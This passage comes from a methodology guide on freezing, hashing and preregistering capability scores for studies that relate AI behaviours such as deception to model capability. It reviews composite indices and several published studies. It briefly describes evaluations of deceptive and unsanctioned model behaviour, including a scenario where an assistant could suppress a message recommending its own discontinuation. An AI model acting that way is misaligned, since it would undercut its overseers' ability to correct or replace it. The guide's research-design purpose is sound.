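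Estimated capability scores need testing before a team uses them. The teamwork study used a statistical model to fill in results for tasks that some models had never taken, and checked the method by hiding known results and comparing them with the estimates. The filled-in scores were 0.4 points too high on average, compared with 1.2 points too high when the missing tasks were left out. A team can run the same check on its capability scores before it sees any outcome, and drop estimation if the errors are large compared with the gaps between models.

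The cleanest rule for later models is to leave out of the capability comparison any model released after the date the capability scores were retrieved, whatever its results. The teamwork study excluded Kimi K3.1 Pro on this basis, although it had the highest teamwork score of any open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

Later models can still provide a second test. Xu and Chen describe a study by Thomas and colleagues that confirmed its result on the first eligible model released after its plan. Xu and Chen consider this a stronger standard than their own freeze, which fixes the rules but can't rule out tuning to particular models. One new model can't confirm a trend, but the team can check whether it falls within the range the original trend predicts. To place the new model on the same axis, the team needs a score from the frozen version of the measure. If the publisher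 has retired that version, the team has to rescore every model on the new version and report this as a separate analysis.

### Saving and hashing the table

The finished table needs one row per model, including the excluded ones. Three rows based on the teamwork study show the main columns:

| Model | Version and retrieval date | Setting behind the score | Setting run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
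| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index 4.3.2, 22 October 2026 | Highest | Lightest available | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September release | Artificial Analysis index 4.3.2, 22 October 2026 | Highest | Lightest available | 39.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | None: released after retrieval | None | Lightest available | Excluded |

Before the file is closed, someone other than its author should check the rows against the saved source page, because any errors left in the file will be frozen with the scores.

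The team then computes a hash of the table file, which is a short string that a standard algorithm calculates from the file's contents. The common algorithm SHA-256 gives 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the table produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string. Anyone who later receives the table can recompute the hash to check that the file is unchanged. Plain text works best, because a spreadsheet program may alter hidden parts of a file each time it saves, which would change the hash even if the scores stayed the same.

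A hash doesn't prove when the table was hashed or that it was the only one. A dishonest team could hash seven tables, one for each of seven capability measures, and later reveal whichever gave the best trend. Any team therefore has to publish its hash in a plan that names one primary measure and has a date that someone else can confirm.

### Registering the plan

Hung committed four analysis rules to the study's repository before the main run began on 12 August 2026. One, similar to the rule for a secondary measure, made the estimate from all 15 questions the headline result and required a second estimate, from 11 of those questions, to be reported beside it even when the two agreed.

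The paper acknowledges that these records "are not a public preregistration lodged with a third party". The difference matters because the owner of a repository can rewrite its history, and the dates in it normally come from the owner's computer. Such a record helps honest researchers keep to their own rules and shows readers what those rules were.

A registry such as the Open Science Framework keeps a time-stamped copy that the researchers can't alter. Xu and Chen froze four studies in turn, each before calling any model on the data reserved for replication and testing, and recorded the hash and time of the freeze in the commit. They also registered the fourth study on the Open Science Framework. Gringras and Salahshoor registered their table of ECI scores there for a capability comparison.

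The registration should contain the score table, or its hash if the team can't publish the scores yet. It should also specify the primary and secondary measures, the correlation coefficient, the significance threshold, and the rules for missing scores and amendments. The team should attach the analysis script if it can, since a script leaves less room for interpretation than a description.

The plan should also say what the team already knows. Xu and Chen disclose that they froze their second study a week after the first, when they had seen the first one's results. They also keep a log of what they had been exposed to, and their later additions to the plans state what they had seen by then. A team that has read earlier papers on deception in the same models should likewise list those papers.

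### Keeping the outcome data apart

A registration shows when a plan existed, but not whether the team had already looked at the outcome. The simplest protection is to register the table before running any behavioural test, when there is no outcome to look at.

If the tests have already run, one person can build the capability table while another holds the outcome data. The second person replaces the model names with codes and keeps the key. After registration, a script joins the two files once and produces the planned result. The team can test the script beforehand on invented or shuffled outcomes, which will catch most programming errors without revealing the real trend. A researcher working alone can't divide the work this way, so is better off building the table before running the tests.

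It also helps to inspect the inputs, as the search that prompted Xu and Chen's studies shows. A fault in the program had sent the model the correct answers as if they were part of the earlier conversation. Checks on what the model had received revealed the fault, which repeating the test on fresh data could not do because the fresh data went through the same program.

A team should also fix the definition of the outcome when it freezes the capability scores. Hung asked the models about the same 15 matters in five different prompt formats. Of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% depended on the format, and only 12.4% held across formats. In a simulation where format had no effect, the format-dependent share seldom exceeded 36.5%. The 87.6% figure comes from only five models, but it stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one model or format.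 A team that froze its capability scores but tried five ways of asking about preferences could still choose the one that gave the trend it wanted.

### Logging deviations

Few studies go exactly to plan, so the team should keep a numbered log of changes from the day of registration. Each entry should give the date, the change, the reason for it and what the person who made it knew about the outcome at the time. It should also give the result with and without the change where the team can compute both.

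The plan for Xu and Chen's fourth study required them to commit a set of hashes before the first model call on the replication data, but they did not do so. They logged this as deviation D001 after they knew the results. They therefore present every result of that study as descriptive, although they had registered the analysis and still report the intervals it specified.

The hashes were there so that readers could check the inputs for changes. Without them, readers have to trust the researchers, so a strict response to the missing file is reasonable even though nothing suggests that anyone altered the inputs. The study also lost little by it. When it compared ways of selecting a harness, five of the eight intervals for accuracy on the rarer answer included zero, as did all eight for accuracy averaged over both answers.

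A capability comparison can use a more graded rule. If a deviation could not have depended on the outcome, for example because a publisher took down a score before the team joined the two files, the result can remain confirmatory with a note. If someone who had seen the trend made the change, the changed analysis is exploratory. If the team cannot tell from the log which case applies, it should follow Xu and Chen and choose the weaker label, exploratory.

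### When the measure turns out to be faulty

One objection to freezing is that the measure may later prove defective. For example, Xu and Chen read the official scoring code of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and found that it picks a random option when a model gives no answer. With ten options, a model that leaves a fifth of the questions blank would gain about two percentage points by luck. Models that often run out of tokens before answering would gain the most, and they might also differ in the behaviour under study.

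The team shouldn't have to keep such a score, but it shouldn't be free to replace any score it comes to dislike either. An amendment rule in the original plan can allow the first and prevent the second:

1. Only a documented fault in the measure permits a change, such as a scoring error or a withdrawal by the publisher. A weak or surprising relation with the outcome never does.
2. The plan names the replacement in advance. The first choice is a corrected version of the same measure, and the second is a named reserve. The reserve is separate from the secondary measure, so the paper still reports two.
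3. The replacement applies to every model, with all the new scores from one version and one day.
4. Someone who has not seen the outcome decides whether the fault meets the first condition.
5. The paper reports the result on both the original and the amended scores.

The MMLU-Pro fault would meet the first condition. The correction is to count blank answers as wrong for every model, which a team with the saved answers can do without seeing any deception results.

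Even under this rule, a team that gets the trend it expected has little reason to look for faults in its benchmark, while a disappointed team may search until it finds one. The faults may all be real, but this uneven searching would still favour the expected result. The team should therefore schedule a final check of the measure for shortly before it joins the scores to the outcome, and carry it out whatever it expects to find.

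If the team finds a fault after that, the frozen analysis remains the registered result, and the team reports the corrected analysis beside it as exploratory. If the fault is minor, the two results will usually be similar. If it is so serious that the scores no longer measure capability, the team can't use the registered result to answer the question and needs a new plan, preferably with new models.

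## What a second, composite measure adds

An amendment rule deals with faults that someone can document. A benchmark can also mislead without such a fault, for example because its questions cover a narrow subject or because the best models have reached its ceiling. Reporting a composite index beside it lets readers see whether the result also holds on a broader measure. The usefulness of this check depends on which benchmarks the composite contains and how its publisher combines them.

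### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses a method from educational testing that places students on one scale even if they sat different exams. It gives each AI model m a single ability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score of the model on the benchmark follows a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has one of 0.21.

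| Ability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Estimating a model's ability from its scores reverses this calculation. Suppose a new model scores 59% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI. The WeirdML score alone implies an ability of 150, and the ARC-AGI score alone implies 145. If both scores are equally noisy, the best-fitting ability is about 145.6. This is much closer to the ARC-AGI estimate because, at this level, a one-point change in ability changes the ARC-AGI score about 2.6 times as much as the WeirdML score.

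The difficulties and slopes are estimated from the same data as the abilities, using models that took several of the same tests. For instance, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort has an ECI of about 142 in Epoch AI's data. It scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. One ability can account for both scores because the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

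*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and fitted it by least squares, choosing the values that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers only about a fifth of the possible model–benchmark pairs, or about seven scores per model.

The current edition uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible abilities for each model. Epoch AI publishes the mean of that range with a 90% interval, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no interval because the other models' positions are measured relative to them. Epoch AI fits all the models together, so new results for some models can slightly change the scores of others.

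### The Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. If benchmark i has weight wᵢ and the model scores sᵢ on it, the index is Σwᵢsᵢ. In the current edition, version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis gives four categories a quarter of the weight each:

| Category | Benchmarks and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
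| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, gives Mistral Large 4's category scores on version 5.0 of the index: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. The model's index score of 26.0 is the average of these four.

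One component, AA-Briefcase, tests long office projects and produces an Elo rating that has to be converted before it enters the index. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 counts as 25% and contributes 3.75 points to the index. Artificial Analysis freezes the rating on the day it adds a model, so later opponents don't change the model's index score.

Artificial Analysis chooses its weights, whereas the ECI's weights follow from the fitted slopes and noise. Neither method is neutral, and Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their fit, even with the same questions. Artificial Analysis runs its tests under standard conditions, while the ECI combines Epoch AI's own runs with results from outside sources, including developers' reports.

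### The principal component in Safetywashing

A third kind of composite comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used it to ask whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They built their capability score as follows:

1. Put the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K.
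2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Find the first principal component, PC₁, which gives each benchmark a weight.
4. Calculate model i's capability score as (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The 12 benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.675 with one another. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or about 70%, of the variance, which is close to the share among chat models. A large first component therefore confirms that benchmarks are correlated but doesn't explain why.

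Ren and colleagues then computed rank correlations between this score and the safety benchmarks. MT-Bench, a conversation test that the field used as a measure of alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. They repeated the calculation with training compute in place of the composite and got 0.80. Compute is a useful second measure because it contains no test questions, so errors in particular benchmarks can't affect it. The score was made for the models in the study, which date from 2024 or earlier, so it has no current version that a team could use.

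### How much the measures share

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, which suggests that a single benchmark and a composite will usually put models in a similar order. The ECI's median correlation with its component benchmarks is higher, at 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. These estimates are rough because some pairs of benchmarks may have had as few as five models in common, and with five models even a rank correlation of 0.90 has a p-value of 0.08.

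A composite agrees with each of its components partly because it contains them. Suppose an index is the plain average of nine equally variable benchmarks, and every pair has a correlation of 0.7. Each benchmark then has a correlation of 0.86 with the index, which falls to 0.82 if the index leaves that benchmark out. The overlap adds little here because most of the agreement comes from whatever all nine benchmarks share. It can matter more in the ECI, where one benchmark may supply a quarter of the evidence for a model with only four scores.

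Some of the remaining variation is systematic. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the ECI's data, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance. The second was borderline significant and separated models by developer. Its weights were positive for tests of agents that operate computers and do office work, and negative for video, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. The analysis filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have affected both components.

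Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their fit. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test of identifying places from images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

This second dimension can change a trend in behaviour. Suppose Claude models deceived less than others of similar overall ability. Giving coding agents more weight in the capability axis would move Claude models further right and make deception appear to fall with capability, while giving vision more weight would move them further left and weaken or reverse the trend. A team can check for this by marking each model's developer on the plot.

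Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. A single ability may improve performance on many tasks, or developers may work on many separate abilities at once because customers want all of them. The developer dimension is weak evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a trend plotted against a composite may partly reflect how much effort developers put into their models, and a second composite built from similar benchmarks would reflect the same effort.

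### What agreement can show

A composite measure can show that a result is not specific to one benchmark's subject. If deception rises with scores on a biology exam and also with an index made up mostly of coding and office work, knowledge of biology is unlikely to explain the trend.

A composite measure can also help when the primary benchmark is saturated. On the ARC-AGI curve, raising ability from 140 to 150 increases the expected score from 25% to 72%. Raising it from 165 to 175 increases the score only from 98.4% to 99.8%, a difference that a few wrongly marked answers could hide. A composite with harder components would separate models in this upper range and could reveal a trend among them.

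Contamination, where a model has seen test questions or close copies of them during training, affects a composite less if it is limited to one benchmark. If leaked questions add 20 points to a model's score on a benchmark with a 10% weight in the Artificial Analysis index, its index score rises by only two points. This is why the bargaining team's four suspicious models ranked so much lower on the index than on the exam.

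A composite gives much less protection when developers optimise for many benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues looked for such optimisation by comparing models' estimated abilities on benchmarks where major developers had published results and on benchmarks where they had not. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. The average p-value was 0.22, so the gap could easily be due to chance. An average across models could still hide inflated scores for a few of them, and Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. A study that compares open and closed models could therefore overrate the open ones on both its primary and secondary measures.

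The two measures can also share errors. If a team uses a developer's reported MMLU score as its primary measure and the ECI uses the same score, a mistake in that score affects both measures. Both comparisons also use the same deception rates, so any errors in those rates affect both.

For these reasons, agreement between the measures is not a replication. Suppose deception is unrelated to capability, but chance produces a significant trend on the primary measure. A replication with new models would find a significant trend in the same direction about 2.5% of the time. By a normal approximation, a second measure on the same models would do so about a third of the time if its correlation with the first is 0.7, and about 60% of the time if the correlation is 0.9. Agreement makes it less likely that the trend depends on one benchmark, but it is weak evidence against a coincidence in this set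 of models.

### When the composite contains the outcome

A composite measure is circular when it includes the behaviour under study. For example, the Artificial Analysis index includes two scores from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge: accuracy, weighted at 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate, weighted at 5%. If a model's hallucination rate falls by 40 percentage points and nothing else changes, its index score rises by two points. A study that plotted this hallucination rate against the index would therefore be plotting it partly against itself.

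Even a component with a small weight can have a large effect when the models score similarly on the rest of the index. Suppose hallucination is unrelated to everything else in the index and has a standard deviation of 25 points across models. If the rest of the index has a standard deviation of 12 points, the 5% component alone creates a correlation of −0.11 between hallucination and the index. In a study limited to leading models, where the rest of the index has a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same component creates a correlation of −0.40.

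The error is in the opposite direction when researchers use the composite to rule out capability as an explanation. Subtracting what the index predicts would then remove part of the hallucination rate, and a safety measure that adds distinct information could look redundant. Ren and colleagues avoided direct overlap by building their capability score from 12 benchmarks and keeping the safety benchmarks separate.

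Some overlaps are harder to see. AutomationBench-AA tests whether agents can complete office workflows, and Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks one of its guardrails. A study of rule-breaking agents that used this score would therefore count some rule-breaking as low capability. The index's components also change between versions, so its overlap with a given test depends on which version a team uses. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench.

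Researchers also disagree about which measures count as capability. Ren and colleagues treated Arena ratings as a measure of alignment and found a correlation of 0.62 with capability. Gringras and Salahshoor use Arena ratings as a capability scale. Either choice can be reasonable, but a single study can't use the ratings, or an index that contains them, as both its capability measure and its outcome.

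The remedy is to remove the overlapping component before freezing the scores. For a weighted average, the adjusted index is (index − w·s)/(1 − w), where w is the component's weight and s is its score. If the index is 40 and the score on a component with a 5% weight is 60, the adjusted index is 37/0.95, or about 38.9. The result may be slightly off for AA-Briefcase, because the published Elo rating can change after Artificial Analysis has frozen the one it uses, as Raschka notes. For the ECI, a team can drop the benchmark and refit the model with the public code that Epoch AI's *Overview* describes.

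Deciding what to do about benchmarks that closely resemble the outcome requires judgement. Removing AA-Omniscience would still leave HLE-Diamond, another test of difficult questions, and models that guess badly on one may do so on the other. The right choice also depends on what the study is measuring. The general ECI in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so it would be fairly separate from the outcome in a study of how well models hack. The Cyber ECI adds 34 such benchmarks, so using it in that study would come close to plotting hacking ability against itself. It could still suit a study of whether skilled hackers are more willing to hack without permission, provided that willingness is measured separately from skill.

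### Which measure comes first

A single benchmark is easier to control because its questions stay the same and a team can run it at the study's own settings. The main argument for putting it first is that readers can tell exactly what the axis measures, which is harder with an index of nine or 41 tests.

A composite is better suited than a single benchmark to claims about general capability, and some evidence suggests that it predicts other measures better. Ho and colleagues used their ability estimates to predict METR's task horizons on a logarithmic scale. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but that result came from only about ten models, and a very high figure is easier to get by chance with so few.

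For a claim about capability in general, the composite should usually be the primary measure. A team that makes an exam its primary measure has committed itself to a conclusion about that exam, even if the broader index shows something else. The single benchmark should be primary when the claim concerns one skill, when the composite can't be separated from the outcome, or when the composite lacks scores at the settings the study used.

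The second measure should overlap with the primary one as little as possible. If the ECI is primary, Arena ratings are a better second measure than Epoch AI's mathematics index, because Epoch AI excludes Elo-style benchmarks from the ECI but builds the mathematics index from a subset of the ECI's benchmarks. If a single exam is primary, the composite should exclude that exam.

### What to report

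The paper should report both results in the abstract and in the same table, using the same type of correlation coefficient and giving an interval for each. Both results should cover the same models. If the secondary measure lacks scores for four of the twenty models, the team should also report the primary result for the other sixteen, so that readers can separate the effect of changing the measure from the effect of losing models.

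| Pattern | Conclusion | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both measures show the trend | The trend holds on the primary measure and probably does not depend on that measure alone | The correlation between the two measures and any benchmarks they share |
| Only the primary shows it | The trend holds on the primary measure, with no claim that it holds on broader or different ones | The secondary result and a test of the difference |
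| Only the secondary shows it | The study found no clear trend | The secondary result, as a lead to test on new models |
| The signs differ | The primary result stands, but only for the measure it names | Both intervals and a check of the data for errors |

If neither measure shows a trend, the paper reports no clear trend and uses the intervals to show how large a trend the study could have missed.

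When only one of the two measures gives a significant result, the difference between their results may still be due to chance. Suppose that, across 20 models, the outcome correlates at 0.50 with the primary measure (p = 0.025) and at 0.40 with the secondary (p = 0.08), and the two measures correlate at 0.90 with each other. A standard test for two correlations that share an outcome gives a p-value of about 0.30 for the difference. The team should report that the primary trend is significant and the secondary result is similar but uncertain, not that the trend disappears on the secondary measure.

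The bargaining team's results are further apart. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the difference between 0.52 on the exam and 0.18 on the index, so the two measures probably do relate differently to deception. If the team had named the exam as its primary measure, it could report that deception rises with exam scores, but it would also have to report the index result and say the trend may not extend to general capability.

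Teams are most tempted to promote the secondary measure when only it shows the expected trend. They may then notice that the primary benchmark was close to its ceiling, or that the composite covers the claim better. Both points may be true, and the paper can discuss them, but they can't change the conclusion, because switching measures would give the team two chances to find a trend.

If the outcome's correlations with the two measures have opposite signs, that often means very little, since correlations of 0.05 and −0.05 are both compatible with no trend. When the measures agree closely, the outcome cannot have large correlations with them in opposite directions. If the measures have a correlation of r with each other, the outcome's correlations with them can be equal in size and opposite in sign only up to √((1 − r)/2), which is 0.22 for r = 0.9. With 20 models, both correlations can be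 significant in opposite directions only if r is below about 0.61. A team that gets this result should first check its table for a reversed scale or misaligned rows. If the table is correct, the measures rank these models too differently for either to stand for capability in general, and the paper's conclusion should name the benchmark instead of referring to "capability".

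## Studies that test one result on several capability measures

The bargaining team could test how much its trend depends on the exam by correlating the same deception rates with other capability measures. Researchers have done this in real studies, using two to seven measures. Changing the capability measure usually doesn't change the direction of a trend, but it often changes the trend's size and significance. Changing the models or the outcome score can matter even more.

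### One set of preferences on seven axes

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues use the Artificial Analysis index throughout *AI Revealed Preferences*. In an appendix, they repeat all 15 of their capability correlations with six other measures: the Arena rating, a version of it adjusted for answer style, the ECI, GPQA Diamond, release date and Artificial Analysis' coding index. The main index ranks the 20 models much as the others do, with rank correlations from 0.75 for the Arena rating to 0.97 for both GPQA Diamond and the coding index.

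Fourteen of the 15 correlations keep the same sign on all six alternative capability measures. The exception is the correlation with how often models choose the shorter version of a creative task. It is almost zero on the main index (r = −0.03), so a change of sign means little.

Keeping the same sign is a fairly weak test, however, and the sizes of the correlations vary a good deal across capability measures. The table gives Pearson's r for five of the outcomes. Preference strength is how far a model's choices between two questions depart from an even split. The essays and tool calls come from sessions in which the models were free to choose what to do.

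| Outcome | Models | Artificial Analysis index | Arena | ECI | GPQA Diamond | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference strength | 20 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Tool calls per session | 20 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Essay length | 20 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Tedium aversion, models that always reason first | 9 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
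| Tedium aversion, models run without reasoning | 9 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The appendix gives no p-values for the six alternative measures, but the coefficients and the numbers of models are enough to determine which correlations are significant at the 0.05 level. Seven of the 15 correlations are significant on all six measures, including those for preference strength and tool calls. Three are significant on none, including the one for essay length. The other five are significant on only some of the measures.

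Tedium aversion, one of the paper's headline findings, is in this last group. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, its correlation with capability is significant on the main index (p = 0.01), GPQA Diamond and the coding index, but not on the Arena rating (p of about 0.12). The appendix reports tedium aversion only by reasoning setting, so it doesn't show how much the pooled trend across all 20 models depends on the capability measure. With the Gemini models left out, the significance of that trend already depends on which correlation coefficient is used.

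The correlations in the table vary partly because the measures don't all cover the same models. Epoch AI had no ECI score for four of the 20 models and no GPQA score for five. The correlation of 0.90 between tedium aversion and GPQA is therefore based on six models, while the correlation of 0.83 with the main index is based on nine.

The six alternatives are also fewer than six independent checks. Two are versions of the Arena rating, and the coding index comes from the same publisher as the main index and probably shares some of its tests. The ECI, GPQA Diamond, the Arena rating and release date differ more in how they are made and provide most of the information.

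Release date correlates with preference strength about as strongly as the measures of ability do, at 0.62 compared with 0.51 for the main index. The data therefore can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of anything else that changed as developers released newer models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues say they have too few models to tell which measure fits best, and they do not claim that any of the seven causes the trends.

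They conclude that "the findings do not depend on the index." This fairly describes the signs of the correlations and the seven correlations that are significant on every alternative index. It is too strong for tedium aversion, because a team using only the Arena rating would probably have reported a weak and uncertain trend.

### Whether the results guided the choice

A table like this one shows how much a result depends on the capability measure, but not why the authors put one measure first. The table could be identical whether they committed to the Artificial Analysis index before the experiments or tried all seven measures and put their favourite first.

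*AI Revealed Preferences* mentions no preregistration. Its references give retrieval dates of 2 August 2026 for the Arena ratings and 4 August for the Epoch AI scores, but none for the main index. The stated reason for choosing that index is that many of the models had saturated MMLU. This is a good reason because it concerns only the capability scores, but readers have to trust that it came before the results.

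The coefficients provide some indirect evidence about whether the results influenced the choice of index. The main index gives a weaker correlation with preference strength than any of the six alternatives, so it would have been a poor choice for a team that wanted strong trends. The same is true for the number of distinct topics that models explore in a free session, where the correlation is 0.56 on the main index and between 0.58 and 0.72 on the others. But for tedium aversion among the always-reasoning models, the main index gives a stronger trend than five of the six alternatives, which would have suited a team that cared most about that result. The overall pattern makes a deliberate search for strong trends unlikely, but it can't exclude the possibility that one important result influenced the choice.

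Reporting all seven measures means it matters less whether the main index was fixed in advance, since a reader who distrusts it can check the others. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues also repeated every capability correlation, including the ones near zero. This helps because retesting only the positive results could show that a trend was fragile, but not that the team had missed one.

A full table of results still leaves researchers some freedom. As in a multiverse analysis, they can choose the alternative measures after seeing the results, and they also decide how to interpret mixed results. If a trend is significant on three measures but not on four others, one team may call it robust because its sign never changes, and another may call it unreliable. If the plan names a primary measure, researchers settle how to interpret mixed results before they know which interpretation would be more convenient.

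### Three axes with different models

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, asked whether language models make the same reasoning mistakes as people. They used a theory that people keep several possibilities in mind and drop some of them too early when new information arrives. For example, suppose you know that a woman is either quiet and clever or tall and athletic, and you then learn that she is quiet. Many people conclude that she is clever. This doesn't follow, because she could be quiet, tall and athletic.

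The theory has a software version that predicts which wrong conclusions people will draw. The researchers used it to generate 383 problems and gave them to 38 models. They measured the share of each model's wrong answers that matched the predicted human fallacy, and used the Arena rating as their main capability measure. They then repeated the comparison with estimates of training compute and with the average score on HELM Capabilities, a group of benchmarks, for the models with these figures.

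| Capability measure | Models | Statistic reported | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rating | 38 | Spearman's ρ | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Training compute | 19 | Spearman's ρ | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| HELM average | 9 | Pearson's r, exponential fit | 0.80 | 0.01 |

All three results are positive and significant, which supports a positive trend but leaves its size uncertain. The correlation seems to grow from the Arena rating to compute to HELM, but the number of models falls in the same order, and with nine models a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant. Approximate 95% intervals run from 0.05 to 0.61 for the Arena rating, from 0.05 to 0.77 for compute and from 0.28 to 0.96 for HELM. They overlap so much that the three measures may well have the same relation to the outcome.

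The HELM figure also uses a different statistic, from an exponential fit that correlates capability with the logarithm of the fallacy share. On the Arena rating, switching to this statistic raised Pearson's r from 0.36 to 0.41. A team could compare the capability measures directly by using one statistic for all of them and recalculating the Arena correlation twice, once for the 19 models with compute estimates and once for the nine with HELM scores.

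Richardson and colleagues prefer the Arena rating because, they argue, developers now build models in such different ways that size may no longer indicate ability, whereas the ratings reflect performance whatever the design. They took the ratings from a file dated 23 April 2025 and the other two measures from websites on 30 July. These dates are consistent with choosing the Arena rating first and adding the other two measures later as checks, but they don't prove that order, because a retrieval date shows only when somebody last collected the data.

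The trend was more sensitive to the choice of outcome. The share of all answers that were correct had no relation to the Arena rating (r = 0.004), and an exploratory analysis found no significant relation between the rating and the share of all answers that were fallacies. A larger share of the more capable models' mistakes resembled human ones, but this does not show that these models commit more human fallacies overall. Changing the capability measure would not have revealed this distinction.

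### Capability in four groups

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, used capability in another way. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In a preregistered study, they placed 23 models in 11 simulated situations, mostly office work, where each model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant sorting a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant.

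The researchers varied 12 features of these situations independently, such as whether the model's goals conflicted with those of its users and whether somebody threatened to replace it. They collected 628,653 samples and used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. They also asked whether more capable models respond more strongly to particular features.

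The paper sorts the models into four groups by METR's task horizons. Where METR had not tested a model, the paper places it by its release date and the capabilities of other models from the same developer. An appendix repeats the analysis with the ECI.

When models are grouped by capability, small differences between two measures have no effect as long as every model stays in its group. But each group contains only five or six models, so a single model that crosses a boundary can noticeably change a group's result. Under the fallback rule, the axis is a task horizon for some models and partly a date for others.

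The groups differ in developer as well as capability, a larger problem that a second measure would not solve. All three Meta models are in the lowest group, and all three Google models are in the second lowest. The top two groups contain only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A behavior common to Meta's models would therefore look like an effect of low capability on any measure that kept them in the lowest group.

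For example, one of the two most consistent trends across the four groups in the study concerned the amount of irrelevant material in the situation. When Järviniemi and colleagues plotted the models one by one, they found that extra material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's misbehave less, while Google's hardly changed and OpenAI's gave mixed results. The researchers concluded that the effect was better described as a difference between model families than as a trend in capability.

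The other consistent trend, a stronger response to conflicting goals, held up better but has a similar weakness. The effect was especially large in the three Claude 4.5 models, above all when a user asked the model to send an email about an urgent purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. The study counts asking first as unsanctioned, although it may have been harmless caution.

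The researchers say they are more confident in the effects they measured on individual models than in the capability trends. They also report departing from their preregistration by dropping three expensive models, changing a statistical baseline, and fitting one regression instead of the planned two. None of these departures changed the rule for sorting the models by capability.

### One axis and several outcome scores

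*Safety, or Just Capability?* allows a direct comparison between changing the axis and changing the outcome. One of its four safety benchmarks, R-Judge, shows a model 571 records of what AI agents did and asks it to label each record safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues calculated four scores from the same set of answers:

- Specificity is the share of harmless records that the model labels safe.
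- Recall is the share of unsafe records that it labels unsafe.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and recall.
- F1, the benchmark's official score, combines recall with precision, the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are right.

They then computed the rank correlation of each score with MMLU and with GPQA across 20 models.

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
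|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Switching between MMLU and GPQA as the capability measure changes these correlations by 0.08 to 0.22. The largest change, for balanced accuracy, is big enough to affect how a paper would describe the result, but the correlation is significant with either measure. Switching from specificity to F1 changes the correlation by 0.60 on MMLU and 0.55 on GPQA, and in both cases turns a non-significant result into a clear one.

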